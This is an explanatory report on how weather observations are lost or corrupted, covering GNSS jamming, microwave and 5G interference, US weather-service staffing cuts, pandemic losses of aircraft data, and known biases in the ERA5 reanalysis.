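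Nobody appears to have published the share of aircraft weather reports that were missing or wrong. The 27.4% figure for the Baltic is not the share of weather data lost there, because only some aircraft send weather reports. The programme coordinated by WMO involves about 43 airlines. Their aircraft's thermometers work without GNSS. Wind measurements are more exposed, because an aircraft calculates wind as the difference between its motion over the ground, which GNSS may supply, and its motion through the air. But many airliners also have inertial navigation, which tracks movement with onboard sensors and can take over for a while.

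Public maps of GNSS interference often rely on the signal-quality figure that aircraft broadcast with their positions. Kriezis and colleagues warn that this figure also worsens when the upper atmosphere disturbs the signals or when few satellites are in view, so some apparent interference is natural. The maps are also blank where few aircraft fly or nobody receives their broadcasts. These places tend to have few aircraft weather reports too.

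### Gaps in radio occultation

Radio occultation uses GNSS signals to measure the atmosphere. When a navigation satellite rises or sets behind the Earth as viewed from a satellite in low orbit, the signal between them passes through the atmosphere, which bends and delays it. The operator knows where both satellites are, so can use the delay to calculate how much the signal bent at each height. Forecasting centres use the bending to correct temperature, pressure and humidity. The number of radio occultation profiles available grew from about 7,000 a day in 2020 to about 20,000 a day in 2022, according to GPS World's *Recent GPS jamming in regions of geopolitical conflict*.

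A gap in this supply grew over Europe and the Middle East in 2023. GPS World's *A Black Hole in Earth science* shows monthly maps of occultations from Spire, which operates a large fleet of small satellites. In January, the area without GPS occultations was confined to the war zone in Ukraine. By December, it extended across much of eastern Europe and the Middle East. The maps count only measurements that used GPS, but Spire's receivers also track Galileo and Russia's GLONASS, so the true gap may have been smaller.

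Jammers probably account for only part of the loss. To help military receivers resist jamming, the United States can change how GPS satellites divide their power, which can weaken the civil signals over a region. Spire's processing flags an occultation as bad if the signal falls below a set strength, so some observations were lost because of a defence against jamming and a quality check that worked as intended.

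The same check can remove data needed to map the interference. Wu (2024), in *GNSS Signal Jamming as Observed from Radio Occultation*, measures jamming when the Earth completely blocks the navigation satellite. The receiver should then detect only noise, so any extra power probably comes from a transmitter on the ground. Maps for 2020 to 2023 show strong jamming around the eastern Mediterranean, the Middle East and northern Africa, with jamming spreading into northern Europe after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The 2023 map has a blank patch inside the jammed region because quality control had already removed the data there. The method is also too coarse to pinpoint a transmitter, since each receiver takes in a strip of the surface about 1,800 km wide.

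Lost occultations are difficult to count because they leave no record. Parra Ortega (2024), in *Assessing the impact of Radio Frequency Interference on GNSS Radio Occultation Measurements*, solved this at EUMETSAT, the organisation that operates Europe's weather satellites. A computer program used the satellites' orbits to predict when each occultation should occur, and Parra Ortega compared the predictions with the measurements that arrived. The analysis covered at least a month of data from 2021 to 2024 from the satellites Metop-B and Metop-C.

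Both missed and degraded occultations clearly increased, especially over eastern Europe. An earlier study had found that interference did little harm to the quality of Metop's occultations, but it examined only those that had arrived. A comparison of five satellite missions for September 2022 found that interference affected some more than others. The pattern of degraded measurements suggested that other factors were also involved, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to jamming.

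### Finding the sources from orbit

Studies published in 2026 show how much interference satellites can detect and how much they miss. Two of them use CYGNSS, a group of small NASA satellites that measure ocean winds with a form of radar that uses GPS signals reflected from the sea. Part of each measurement covers the time before a reflection could have reached the satellite, even by the shortest path. Extra power in that part is a sign of interference, which can also degrade the wind measurement.

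Boumeftah, Klimas and Karabulut Kurt (2026), in *Space-Based GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Detection Evaluation Through Multi-Satellite Data Integration*, tested how much a larger fleet improves detection. Using the satellites' actual paths on 17 and 18 December 2025, they simulated 1,000 transmissions at random places and times for each of several durations. One satellite had a 2% chance of passing close enough to catch a five-minute transmission, and seven had an 11.5% chance. These figures may be too high, because the simulation counted any transmission within 527 km as detected, however weak it was. CYGNSS also stays within about 40° of the equator, so it can monitor Beirut but not Ukraine or the Baltic.

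Shin and Son (2026) point out in *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* that mountains, or an error in the assumed height of the ground, can produce unusual power readings similar to those caused by interference. Each satellite records four channels at once, and interference may affect only one of them. In one of their examples, the channels read 36, 38, 39 and 43 decibels against an alarm level of 41. The average of 39 would not have raised the alarm, but the highest value would have.

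Shin and Son tested both rules at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where disturbed aircraft signals and official notices of GPS tests gave independent evidence of interference. Using the highest value, with extra checks to remove brief isolated spikes, raised the chance of detection by 6.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 9.4) without adding false alarms.

Not all sources of interference are on the ground. *Chasing Lightning* (Clements, Kriezis and Humphreys, 2026) examined data from 165 ground stations from January 2019 to May 2026. On 75 days, GPS reception at one or more stations dropped by at least 5 decibels, to about a third of its normal quality or less, while other stations across Europe, Greenland or Canada were also disturbed. The largest drop, in Poland in 2025, was 10 decibels, to a tenth of normal. No transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could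 have reached all the affected stations at once.

On 11 February 2026, receivers in Amsterdam and Trondheim both recorded one of these bursts. The researchers tracked the difference in arrival time between the two cities for two seconds and compared it with the orbits of known satellites. Two satellites matched. One, a Starlink satellite, was over the Pacific at the time and below the horizon for every affected station. The other was Cosmos 2546, a Russian missile-warning satellite. It was launched in 2020, so it can't explain the bursts in 2019, but on all 75 days at least one satellite in its group was high in the sky over every affected station.

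The bursts came mainly during working hours on weekdays, which suggests that people controlled them. The timing doesn't show that anyone meant to disrupt navigation, since the interference could be a by-product of some other use of the satellites. Clements and colleagues did not study weather observations, but the effect on weather data is probably very small. Bursts on the GPS frequency typically lasted three to five seconds, and even a hundred ten-second bursts on each of the 75 days would add up to only about 21 hours in more than seven years.

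### Contaminated microwave measurements

A microwave satellite records the radiation it detects as a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same amount. A transmitter in the satellite's view makes the scene look too warm. Weather and surface conditions can make a reading higher or lower than a forecast model predicts, but interference almost always raises it.

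Onrubia and colleagues, who include scientists at ECMWF, surveyed frequencies from 6 to 200 GHz with four satellite instruments. Most of the data came from 2022, with some from 2023. Their software flagged readings that were too warm for the latitude, differed sharply from neighbouring readings, or did not fit those from the satellite's other channels.

| Band | Legal status | Interference found |
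|---|---|---|
| 6.4–7.7 GHz | Shared with transmitters | Heaviest; the United States, India, Ukraine, Indonesia, Thailand and North Sea oil rigs |
| 10.6–10.7 GHz | Mostly shared | Moderate; seas around Europe, the UK, Japan and Turkey |
| 18.6–18.8 GHz | Shared | Moderate; US coasts, including Hawaii |
| 23.6–24 GHz | Reserved for passive use | Rare but very strong readings in 17 places |
| 36–37 GHz | Shared | One very strong reading, in Turkey |
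| 50 GHz and above | Partly reserved | No clear cases |

Much of this interference is legal. Companies are allowed to transmit in the shared bands, and a telecommunications service produces the strong signal across Indonesia and Thailand. Around Europe, the satellite picks up other satellites' television broadcasts reflected off the sea. Some instruments may also be sensitive to frequencies just outside their intended band.

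The result above 50 GHz is the most reassuring for weather forecasts, because satellites measure the temperature of the atmosphere at 50 to 60 GHz and much of its humidity near 183 GHz. They use the lower bands mainly to measure sea-surface temperature, sea ice, rain and wind over the ocean. But natural variation is larger at high frequencies, so weak interference there would be harder to notice.

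To check the flags, the researchers compared the readings with ECMWF's background forecast. Over open ocean at the lowest frequencies, the two normally agree to within about 1 °C. Most flagged readings over the sea were 5 to 20 °C warmer than the forecast, and over land differences of 20 °C were common. The researchers counted any flag on a reading colder than expected as a false alarm, and estimated that the software wrongly flagged only 0.05 to 0.2% of clean readings. The software therefore seems good at finding strong interference, but contamination of a degree or two could easily pass as weather, and quality control is worst at handling small, persistent faults like this.

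The researchers deliberately set the alarm levels without a forecast model. With one, the software would have tended to keep data that agreed with the model, and those data could not have corrected the model's errors.

Since 2022, an instrument on the International Space Station has found strong interference near 18.7 GHz, though it receives a wider range of frequencies than the one in the survey. At about 1.4 GHz, which satellites use to measure soil moisture, interference had been declining worldwide. In 2024 the wars in Ukraine and Myanmar reversed that trend, and measurements over Europe and much of South and South-East Asia were heavily contaminated. Onrubia and colleagues recommend real-time monitoring, because operational models may otherwise take in contaminated data for a year or two before anyone discovers the source.

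Conventional radar satellites have the same problem. Europe's Sentinel-1 satellites send out pulses near 5.4 GHz and record the echoes, and powerful radars on the ground can leave bright stripes across their images. The images are mainly used to map sea ice, floods and land movement, so the stripes matter less to daily forecasts than contamination of the microwave instruments does.

### The dispute over 5G

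Water vapour has a weak emission peak near 22 GHz, and weather satellites measure it at 23.8 GHz. They can't move to a quieter frequency because the physics of the water molecule fixes where the signal is. International rules reserve 23.6 to 24 GHz for passive use. In 2019 governments opened 24.25 to 27.5 GHz to 5G mobile networks, which left a gap of 0.25 GHz. No transmitter confines all its power to its own band, so the dispute was over how much 5G power could leak into the satellites' band.

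The dispute was sharpest in the United States, which auctioned licences near 24 GHz in 2019. That May, Neil Jacobs, then NOAA's acting head, told Congress that leakage could eliminate about 77% of the data from passive microwave satellites and reduce forecast accuracy by up to 30%. Ajit Pai, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, replied that the underlying study was based on faulty assumptions and did not account for how 5G antennas focus their beams. Both sides relied on simulations because hardly any 5G equipment was operating in the band.

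In November 2019, the World Radiocommunication Conference set compromise limits on the power that one base station may leak into any 200 MHz of the protected band.

| Limit | Decibel-watts | Milliwatts |
|---|---|---|
| US rule at the time of the auction | −20 | 10 |
| International limit now | −33 | 0.5 |
| International limit for stations that start operating after 1 September 2027 | −39 | 0.13 |
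| Limit WMO had sought | −55 | 0.003 |

As of December 2026, the looser international limit still applies, although the European Union adopted the stricter one for new stations from January 2024. Stations that start operating before the September 2027 deadline may continue to follow the looser limit after it. Even the stricter limit allows about 40 times as much leakage as WMO wanted. Whether that is too much depends on how many stations operate within the area covered by one satellite reading, which is many square kilometres.

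Measurements haven't resolved the dispute. Onrubia and colleagues found interference at 23.8 GHz in 17 places, to their knowledge the first confirmed cases in this band. The largest group of readings was near Lanzhou in China, and others were in Haifa, Istanbul, Warsaw and Moscow. They mention 5G as a possible source of interference but do not attribute any of these cases to it. Fixed radio links and amateur radio also use neighbouring frequencies.

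None of the 17 places was in the United States. This is only weak evidence against leakage from American 5G, because the researchers looked for readings above 350 kelvin (77 °C), which is hotter than almost any natural surface. The disputed leakage would probably raise readings by far too little to reach that threshold. A fair test would compare average readings over the same cities before and after the networks began operating, and allow for changes in the weather.

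### Intent and the effect on forecasts

No published monitoring study has found interference aimed at weather data. The known causes are mostly military or commercial. RNT Foundation (2025) reproduces a summary of research that attributes the overwhelming majority of recent GNSS outages to accidental leakage, devices people use to hide their location, and electronic warfare spilling over from conflicts. Jamestown Foundation's *Russian GPS Games in the Baltic Sea Region* suggests that interference in the Baltic may partly be a side effect of Russia's defence against Ukrainian drones, but adds that Russia benefits from the disruption either way.

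Monitoring can establish where and when a signal was strong, and sometimes which transmitter sent it, but not what the operator intended. Someone trying to disrupt weather balloons near a war zone might leave the same traces as someone defending a city against drones. The lack of known cases of deliberate targeting is still some evidence against it, because military motives already explain why GNSS interference is concentrated around conflicts.

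The number of observations that forecasting centres lose to interference is also unclear. The Finnish institute's "a few times" is one of the few public statements from a weather service, and EUMETSAT's study concerns measurements that never reached the centres. No forecasting centre appears to publish a regular count of the observations it loses or rejects because of interference. Such a count would be hard to produce, because a centre that rejects a balloon's wind measurement may not know whether the cause was spoofing, a faulty receiver or an error in its own forecast. Satellite operators' quality control also removes some data before they reach the centres.

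Even a complete count of lost observations would not show how much forecasts suffered, because a lost occultation matters little if another satellite, a balloon and several aircraft have measured the same air, and much more if none has. No centre appears to have rerun its forecasts to measure the effect of the 2023 gap. Authenticated navigation signals could help receivers reject false positions, but they would not restore observations lost to jamming.

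ECMWF trained its AI model AIFS mainly on ERA5 data that end in 2022, so the worst of the GNSS losses over Europe came too late to affect most of what the model learned. These losses can still affect its forecasts through the current analysis, and developers who train models on later years will include the period when the losses were worst.

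## Observations lost through budget cuts, ended services and the pandemic

Observations are also lost, or put at risk, when a weather service has too few staff to launch its balloons, a navy plans to shut down an old data service, or a pandemic grounds airliners. These losses are easier to study than those from jamming because they usually have a date and an official notice, but their effect on forecasts is still hard to show.

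### Fewer balloons over the United States

Gizmodo reports that the US government fired 880 NOAA employees in February 2025 and that the agency approved more than 1,000 deferred resignations or buyouts two months later. The National Weather Service, NOAA's forecasting arm, lost about 15% of its staff, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data*. ARLnow puts the loss at roughly 600 people.

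Balloon launches were disrupted early because someone has to prepare and release each balloon at a fixed hour. According to The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts*, the Weather Service suspended launches at Kotzebue, Alaska, on 27 February and warned in early March of interruptions at Albany, New York, and Gray, Maine. Albany then missed 14 morning launches in about two weeks, while Gray missed none. On 20 March the service suspended launches at Omaha and Rapid City and cut six other sites, from Colorado to Michigan, from two launches a day to one.

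That makes eleven sites. Euronews (2025) reported that two meteorologists had counted 14 of 83 US sites with reduced launches or none, but three of those had older problems, two from a helium shortage and one from coastal erosion. Together, the eleven sites lost about 13 launches a day, or 8% of the 166 that the 83 sites would make on a full schedule. ECMWF counted about 800 active balloon stations worldwide in the 2010s, so the loss was around 1% of the global total.

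The pattern changed in 2026, and by July more than 25 sites were routinely delaying their morning balloon launch until midday, according to ARLnow. A late launch is still more useful than none. The meteorologist Frank Marsik explained in Bridge Michigan that the missing data would affect the computer forecasts that start at 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., but that launches at other times would help those that start at 1 p.m. and 1 a.m. A midday launch is less helpful to forecasters who analyse the morning's conditions by hand before afternoon storms.

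Morning weather balloon launches resumed on 1 November 2026. Alan Gerard, a former NOAA meteorologist, compared the daily maps of available soundings and found that the 31 October map still had large gaps from the Plains westward, while the next day's covered almost the whole country. *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (Gerard, 2026) reports that a notice several weeks earlier had ordered every site to return to the hours that WMO requires. CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* also describes a nationwide instruction. Gerard believed that the gaps in Alaska, which began earlier, were continuing. Those gaps matter beyond the state because weather there often moves into the rest of North America.

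Although the schedule has been restored, the missed soundings have left permanent gaps in the record that future reanalyses will use. Anyone using that record to study long-term change will also have to account for launches that moved from morning to midday, because temperatures near the ground differ between those times.

### The military microwave satellites

On 25 June 2025 NOAA gave users five days' notice that they would lose data from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program, a group of ageing military weather satellites. The satellites were still working, but a US Navy centre was due to stop processing and distributing their data. The satellites' microwave instrument detects radiation that passes through most cloud, so forecasters can use it to see the structure of a hurricane at night, when ordinary images show only the cloud tops. Researchers also rely on it for the long record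 of sea-ice extent.

The stated reason was a cybersecurity risk to the Navy's computers. NASA asked for more time, and the deadline moved to 31 July. Shortly before that date, the Navy announced that it had found a way to modernise its systems and keep supplying the data until the instruments failed or the programme ended, which it then expected to happen in September 2026. The feared data gap during the 2025 hurricane season did not occur.

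NOAA had said its hurricane forecasts would remain accurate because the data were one source among many. Other satellites carry microwave instruments, but each passes over a given storm only a few times a day, so losing some of them leaves longer gaps between observations. Five days' notice would also have been too short for any centre to measure how the loss affected its analysis, let alone retrain a model on the changed analysis. ECMWF used five months of prototype data to adapt AIFS to a planned change in its analyses.

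### Budget requests and ocean observations

The White House's request for fiscal year 2026 would have cut NOAA's budget by about a quarter and abolished its research office as a separate division. Congress rejected the cuts in draft spending bills in January 2026, according to SpaceDaily. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that the final budget largely ignored them. The administration proposed another cut, of $1.6 billion, for the following year, according to DW.

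Proposed and approved budgets are poor evidence of whether observations continued. The Weather Service reduced its balloon launches in early 2025 because staff had left, before Congress had voted on the 2026 request. The shortage of morning soundings then lasted for most of 2026, despite a budget close to the old level.

Rehiring has been slow. A Weather Service spokesperson told Dineen that the agency had filled 280 posts but was still hundreds short. Most of the openings are for entry-level staff. Craig McLean, a former acting chief scientist of NOAA, estimates that the agency lost 27,000 years of experience. The figure is hard to check, but new staff need training before they can replace a senior forecaster or someone who knows why a particular instrument reads low.

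Most of the evidence on ocean observations concerns losses that people fear may come. The Lawrence Times' *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026) reported in June that the latest budget request included deep cuts to ocean monitoring. Scientists worry most about Argo, a set of some 4,000 drifting robotic floats that measure temperature and salinity below the surface. Thirty countries contribute, but the United States provides about half of the floats, according to Science|Business' *Trump’s assault on science has spread beyond US borders*.

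If the United States stopped deploying Argo floats, the array would shrink gradually. A float lasts roughly five years, so about 400 of the roughly 2,000 American floats, a tenth of the whole array, would fail each year without being replaced. Indian officials have warned that losing Argo data would make the country's monsoon forecast significantly less accurate (The Economist, 2026). Forecasts for the next few days depend more on surface instruments. When NOAA (2026) withheld data from all drifting buoys from its global model last winter, the error in surface pressure was 15% larger at the start of the forecast but only about 3% larger after two days.

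### Gaps in other countries' networks

Russia cut weather balloon launches to save money before the United States did. Its weather service went down to one launch a day in early 2015, then returned to two that April. ECMWF later recorded similar reductions in Mexico and Brazil. It also noted that several remote island stations, some of them the only ones for a long way in any direction, had stopped reporting or planned to.

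Poorer countries have a more persistent problem, because many never had enough stations or can't afford to run those they have. In Africa, balloon soundings fell by about half between 2015 and 2020. WMO's members have agreed on a minimum called the Global Basic Observing Network, which requires hourly reports from surface stations no more than about 200 km apart and twice-daily launches from balloon stations no more than about 500 km apart.

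At that spacing, the United States needs about 40 balloon stations, and it has twice as many. Even with eleven sites affected, it had more soundings for its area than most of Africa has in a normal year. But eight of the eleven were in the band of states from Colorado and Wyoming to Michigan, leaving a significant gap there that the national average doesn't show.

In 2022, WMO and two other United Nations agencies opened the Systematic Observations Financing Facility to help the poorest countries meet the minimum standard for weather observations. Earlier aid projects often paid for a station but left the host country to find money for balloons, spare parts and staff, and many stations stopped reporting as a result. The fund pays for new equipment and also contributes to running costs as long as the country shares its readings internationally. This arrangement makes sense because a sounding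 from a poor country improves forecasts far beyond its borders. The fund depends on donor governments, several of which have been cutting foreign aid.

European governments have begun to expand their own data collection to rely less on the United States, according to The Japan Times (2025). This will partly protect against future American cuts, but new instruments in Europe can't replace weather balloons launched from Alaska.

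### What the pandemic did to aircraft data

The loss of aircraft reports in 2020 was much larger than any loss from the American cuts, and it happened within weeks. Between 3 and 23 March, the number of reports available to ECMWF fell by 65% over Europe and 42% worldwide. By May, WMO put the average loss at 75 to 80%, and at close to 90% in the southern hemisphere. The figures differ mainly because flights stopped at different times in different places.

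The fall in aircraft reports was not caused by the weather, so it looks like a natural experiment in which comparing forecasts from before and after should show how much the reports improved them. Ying Chen's *COVID-19 Pandemic Imperils Weather Forecast* (2020) compared the errors of forecasts for March to May 2020 with the errors for the same months in 2017 to 2019, using a reanalysis as the reference. Chen found that forecasts of conditions near the ground had become much worse over regions with busy air traffic, such as North America, south-eastern China and Australia, and had also become worse over remote regions. Western Europe seemed unaffected, which Chen attributed to its many other instruments.

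Bruce Ingleby of ECMWF and colleagues at several other forecasting centres disagreed in *The Impact of COVID-19 on Weather Forecasts* (2021). They found it difficult to see any significant decline in the skill of global forecasts, and called Chen's method too simple. Some weather patterns are more predictable than others, so a difference in forecast skill between spring 2020 and earlier springs mixes the effect of the missing aircraft with the effect of the weather that season.

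Some invented numbers show how badly this can blur the result. Suppose that losing the aircraft raises the average forecast error by 2%, and that the average error for a season normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5%. The difference between one season and the mean of three earlier ones then has a standard deviation of

5% × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 5.8%

Losing the aircraft reports makes forecasts about 2% worse, which is only about a third of the standard deviation when comparing one spring with the reports to one without. A single spring could therefore easily show an apparent improvement, or a decline several times too large. Reducing the standard deviation to 1% would take 50 springs with the reports and 50 without. Running the same forecasts twice, with and without the reports, avoids most of the problem because the weather is identical in both.

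Such tests show that aircraft reports matter mostly in the upper troposphere, where airliners cruise. Before the pandemic, ECMWF found that removing all aircraft data made short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at those heights up to 15% worse, with a much smaller effect near the ground. Chen's result is hard to reconcile with this, because losing aircraft data should have worsened forecasts most at flight level and along flight routes. Worse surface forecasts in remote regions seem more likely to come from an unusual season than from missing aircraft data.

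Ingleby and colleagues also thought that Chen had understated the importance of satellites. Fortunately, ECMWF had begun using winds from a new European satellite, Aeolus, in January 2020, and the supply of radio-occultation data grew during the year. Some European weather services also launched extra balloons. Forecasts from the pandemic therefore show the effect of losing most aircraft reports while other data were improving, which doesn't establish that aircraft reports are unimportant. The Eyewall describes the published studies as mixed, with some finding no change beyond the normal noise and others finding a decline in certain regions. Both results are plausible, because regional models depend more heavily on aircraft than global ones do.

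### Whether the American cuts have harmed forecasts

The best-known suspected case is from Kansas. On 13 April 2026, five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City, and one tore through buildings in the town of Ottawa. KCUR's *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026) reports that the forecast gave the region only a marginal chance of tornadoes. Davids (2026), the local member of Congress, wrote to the Weather Service that the national Storm Prediction Center had identified no tornado threat in north-eastern Kansas hours before the tornadoes. Several offices in the region had missed or delayed their balloon launch that morning.

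The missing soundings could have contributed, because balloons measure the moisture, temperature and change of wind with height that forecasters use to judge whether storms will rotate. But forecasters also miss tornadoes when every balloon is launched, and nobody can rerun the forecast with measurements that were never taken. The closest test would be to rerun forecasts for days when the same sites did launch balloons, leaving out their soundings, and see how much the forecasts change. If the effect were usually small, the missing balloons would be an unlikely explanation for such a complete miss.

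*Davids Renews Calls for Answers After 25 Missed Weather Balloon Launches* (Office of Rep. Sharice Davids, May 2026) cited public records in which Kansas sites had missed the 7 a.m. balloon launch on 25 of the previous 30 days. Almost any severe storm in the state would therefore have followed a missed launch, so the coincidence on 13 April is weaker evidence than it first appears.

William Gallus, a meteorologist in Iowa, told Dineen that some people who closely follow severe-weather forecasts felt the Storm Prediction Center had issued more imperfect forecasts than usual. This is an informed impression, not a measurement. In Alaska, a typhoon struck while the region had far fewer soundings than normal, and critics faulted the forecasts. Bridge Michigan reported that, as of January 2026, the cuts had not caused meteorologists in Michigan to miss a major storm.

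The statistics so far show no general decline in forecast skill. Mass (2025), a meteorologist's review of the Weather Service's scores, found no loss and noted that five-day rainfall forecasts for the United States were better in March 2025 than in March 2024. That comparison is weak evidence, because most of the reductions were announced on 20 March and so affected less than half of the month, and because some Marches are more predictable than others. A Weather Service spokesperson later said that NOAA's model performance showed "no evidence of degradation".

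European centres were also calm. SpaceDaily reported that, by January 2026, ECMWF head Florian Pappenberger had seen "no operational impact" from the announced cuts. According to The Economist, the Copernicus Climate Change Service calculated that even losing American data would have only a small effect on its forecasts.

These findings don't rule out real local harm. Global forecast scores barely changed when the pandemic removed most of the world's aircraft reports, so the loss of about 1% of the world's balloons should not show up in them. A NASA analysis described by ARLnow found that balloons did more to reduce errors in 24-hour forecasts across the northern hemisphere than any single satellite instrument or all aircraft data. But that result is for all the balloons together, and the missing few could matter much less or, in certain storms, much more. In *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches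 Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs* (Pillion, 2025), the president-elect of the American Meteorological Society compared the cuts to taking bolts out of a steel building without knowing how many it can spare.

The official claim also covers only models, whereas people issue tornado warnings. Gerard thinks the evidence on models is mixed and probably depends on the model, but after many conversations with colleagues is convinced that the gaps reduced forecasters' confidence in their analyses. The sudden return of the morning launches allows a better test than most, because verification scores from the weeks before and after 1 November would involve the same models and mostly the same staff, although the change of season would complicate the comparison.

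Brian Tang of the University at Albany expects existing models to remain about as accurate as they are now. He worries more about future improvement, much of which comes from research laboratories that lost staff in 2025. If he is right, the main harm will be that forecasts fail to improve, and comparing their scores with last year's will not reveal this.

### The case for AI and commercial data

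The administration has presented its cuts as a way to save money and concentrate on essential work. At his confirmation hearing in July 2025, Neil Jacobs, now head of NOAA, supported the proposed budget and promised to prioritise staffing forecast offices. When NOAA introduced its AI models that December, Jacobs emphasised that they could deliver better forecasts sooner and with much less computing power.

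The savings are real, but they come from the step after the analysis, which AIGFS still needs as its starting point. A cheaper model could free money for more observations, but it doesn't reduce the need for them. A model that learns from past weather will also need good new data when the climate or the instruments change.

Commercial data could replace some of the lost observations. WindBorne, an American company, flies balloons that can change height to catch different winds and stay up far longer than an ordinary radiosonde. NOAA's global model began using their readings in August 2025, according to *The Design and Performance of Meteorological Sensors for WindBorne Global Sounding Balloons* (2026). The company's own researchers found the sensors as good as those on standard radiosondes, or sometimes better. In a more independent test, NOAA ran its model with and without the balloons'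 data from several field campaigns, and the forecasts were better with the data.

A long-lived balloon can measure the air over oceans, where the ordinary network is thinnest. It is less suited to taking a reading above Omaha at 7 a.m. every day, and stations are useful for climate records and for calibrating satellites because their readings are that regular. Gerard welcomes WindBorne's data as a supplement to the public network. When data is bought, the contract may limit who else can see and check the raw readings.

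Satellites can also fill part of the gap. CIMSS's *When upper air soundings are missing* directs forecasters to temperature and moisture profiles derived from polar-orbiting satellites. Unlike balloon soundings, these profiles don't include wind.

### Deleted, altered or feared lost

Many people have also reported that the US government is deleting existing data. The most quoted figure, 3,000 datasets removed, is misleading. It comes from the number of entries on data.gov, the government's catalogue, which fell by roughly that much in the administration's first weeks. *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that the count rose by 6,000 in one month of early 2025 and fell by 2,000 in the next because agencies reorganise their websites. One large survey can also appear as hundreds of entries.

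Researchers at the Federation of American Scientists use a stricter test for their own tracker, counting only structured numerical datasets that the government will no longer collect. The tracker listed 38 by September 2026, according to *Trump escalates war on federal data* (Zapler, 2026). They come from across the government and include surveys of food security and mink farming. The federation notes that the old data usually stay online when a collection ends, so the loss is of future data, much as it is when a balloon site is suspended.

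According to an article in Physics Today, NOAA had announced the retirement of at least 25 of its own databases and products since April 2025. Some would stay online without updates, and others would leave the public website but remain available on request. The retired products included satellite records of how clouds affect radiation and a database of disasters costing at least a billion dollars, which the non-profit Climate Central has since taken over. Neither kind of retirement destroys the data, but files available only on request are harder to use and much harder for outsiders to check.

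The evidence of alteration mostly concerns the questions agencies ask and the material they publish. FedScoop's *Meet the former U.S. data chief taking the ‘Lorax’ approach to disappearing* (2026) reports that hundreds of categories have been removed or altered, often without an announcement and often where the data conflict with the administration's political aims. The Environmental Protection Agency has removed climate material from its website, according to the National Security Archive (2025). The same account cites the energy secretary's statement that the administration would alter national climate assessments already published, which are reports rather than measurements.

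No public evidence shows that anyone has changed archived weather observations for political reasons, but two events in 2026 make the fear of such changes easier to understand. In August the Commerce Department, which includes NOAA, removed wording against political interference from its scientific integrity policy. Soon afterwards Reuters reported that the health secretary had asked for two deaths to be removed from an official online tally of measles cases. Zapler describes both events and quotes the White House's reply that it is committed to timely and accurate data and refuses to spend public money on "ideological pet projects". At NOAA, Jacobs has pledged not to delete datasets, according to Science|Business.

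Gradual neglect may be a more likely threat to the data than deletion or falsification. The Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions* says most of the cuts were probably legal, and warns that agencies with fewer staff will spend less time on documentation and upkeep. The measurements could then survive while the records of how they were made deteriorate, and the next reanalysis may treat the effect of an undocumented instrument change as a real change in the weather.

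Critics sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Data Terminations Will Make Hurricane Season More Deadly* (2026) explains how officials use ocean, census and health data in a hurricane, but does not estimate additional deaths. AlterNet's *Businesses are flying blind into a historic El Niño* (2026) argues that companies are losing the climate data they need to manage supply chains, but acknowledges that NOAA's forecasters predicted the El Niño.

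### The German copies

In 2025 the University of Bremen and the Alfred Wegener Institute, a polar research centre, began to copy American data. One of the project's leaders said they were responding to an urgent cry for help from American scientists and NOAA employees (Alfred Wegener Institute, *University of Bremen and AWI Rescue Valuable U.S. Scientific Database*, 2025). The institute later added that NOAA itself had pointed out which datasets were at risk. In July 2026 TU Dresden (2026) described a wider project to protect environmental data, involving six other German institutions.

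Schwägerl (2026), in *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data*, reports that in September 2026 technicians at the German Climate Computing Center in Hamburg were preparing to install about 5 petabytes of storage for copies of American model output. This would add about 2% to the 254 petabytes the centre already holds. The copies are meant to protect American work for the next major United Nations climate assessment, due in 2029, from political interference. Nobody has reported that the simulations have been altered.

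The Hamburg copies will have little direct effect on AI weather models, which learn from reanalyses of past weather rather than from simulations of the future climate. Europe already holds ERA5 and the observations that ECMWF received to make it. Pappenberger told Science|Business that, given the efforts to save historical data, he was less worried about them than about the measurements being made now.

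## Errors in the shared archive and what models inherit from them

Extra copies of ERA5 protect it against deletion but also preserve its errors. ECMWF staff have documented many of these errors, and all the known ones appear to be accidental. Some affect one place for an hour, while others affect a whole layer of the atmosphere for years.

### The cold stratosphere of 2000 to 2006

For the years 2000 to 2006, ERA5 is too cold in the lower stratosphere, roughly 15 to 25 km up, and too warm above about 26 km. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) traces the cold bias to the statistics that control how far the assimilation spreads each correction.

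The distance over which a balloon reading corrects the analysis depends on how far errors in the background are usually correlated. For 2000 onwards, ECMWF used statistics from a recent period with plentiful observations, when background errors were mostly local. At one point over the tropical Pacific, about 30 km up, the correlation between errors fell to 37% over 260 km, compared with 425 km in the statistics ECMWF prepared for 1979. With the shorter distance, each balloon corrected less of the stratosphere. ECMWF had also given balloon temperatures less weight than in its previous reanalysis, ERA-Interim. Both left more of the forecast model's cold bias in the analysis.

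The bias then affected how satellite data were corrected. ECMWF estimates the bias of each satellite instrument during assimilation, and balloon data normally keep that estimate accurate. With the balloons' influence reduced, the estimate relied mostly on the model, which was too cold, so the system treated the satellite readings as too warm and lowered them too much. Radio occultation data fixed most of the problem when they became plentiful in 2006.

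ECMWF noticed a problem in ERA5's stratosphere during production but could not fully fix it before release. It later reran the seven years with the 1979 statistics and published the result as ERA5.1, which fits the lower-stratospheric balloon data about as well as ERA-Interim does. ERA5 and ERA5.1 are very close in the lower and middle troposphere, so the fault matters little for most everyday weather.

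ERA-Interim has a related fault in its data for the period after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. The eruption warmed the lower stratosphere, but the forecast model didn't include the volcanic particles, so the assimilation system treated part of the warming as satellite bias and removed it. ERA5 includes the particles and matches balloon measurements better.

### Jumps and other known faults

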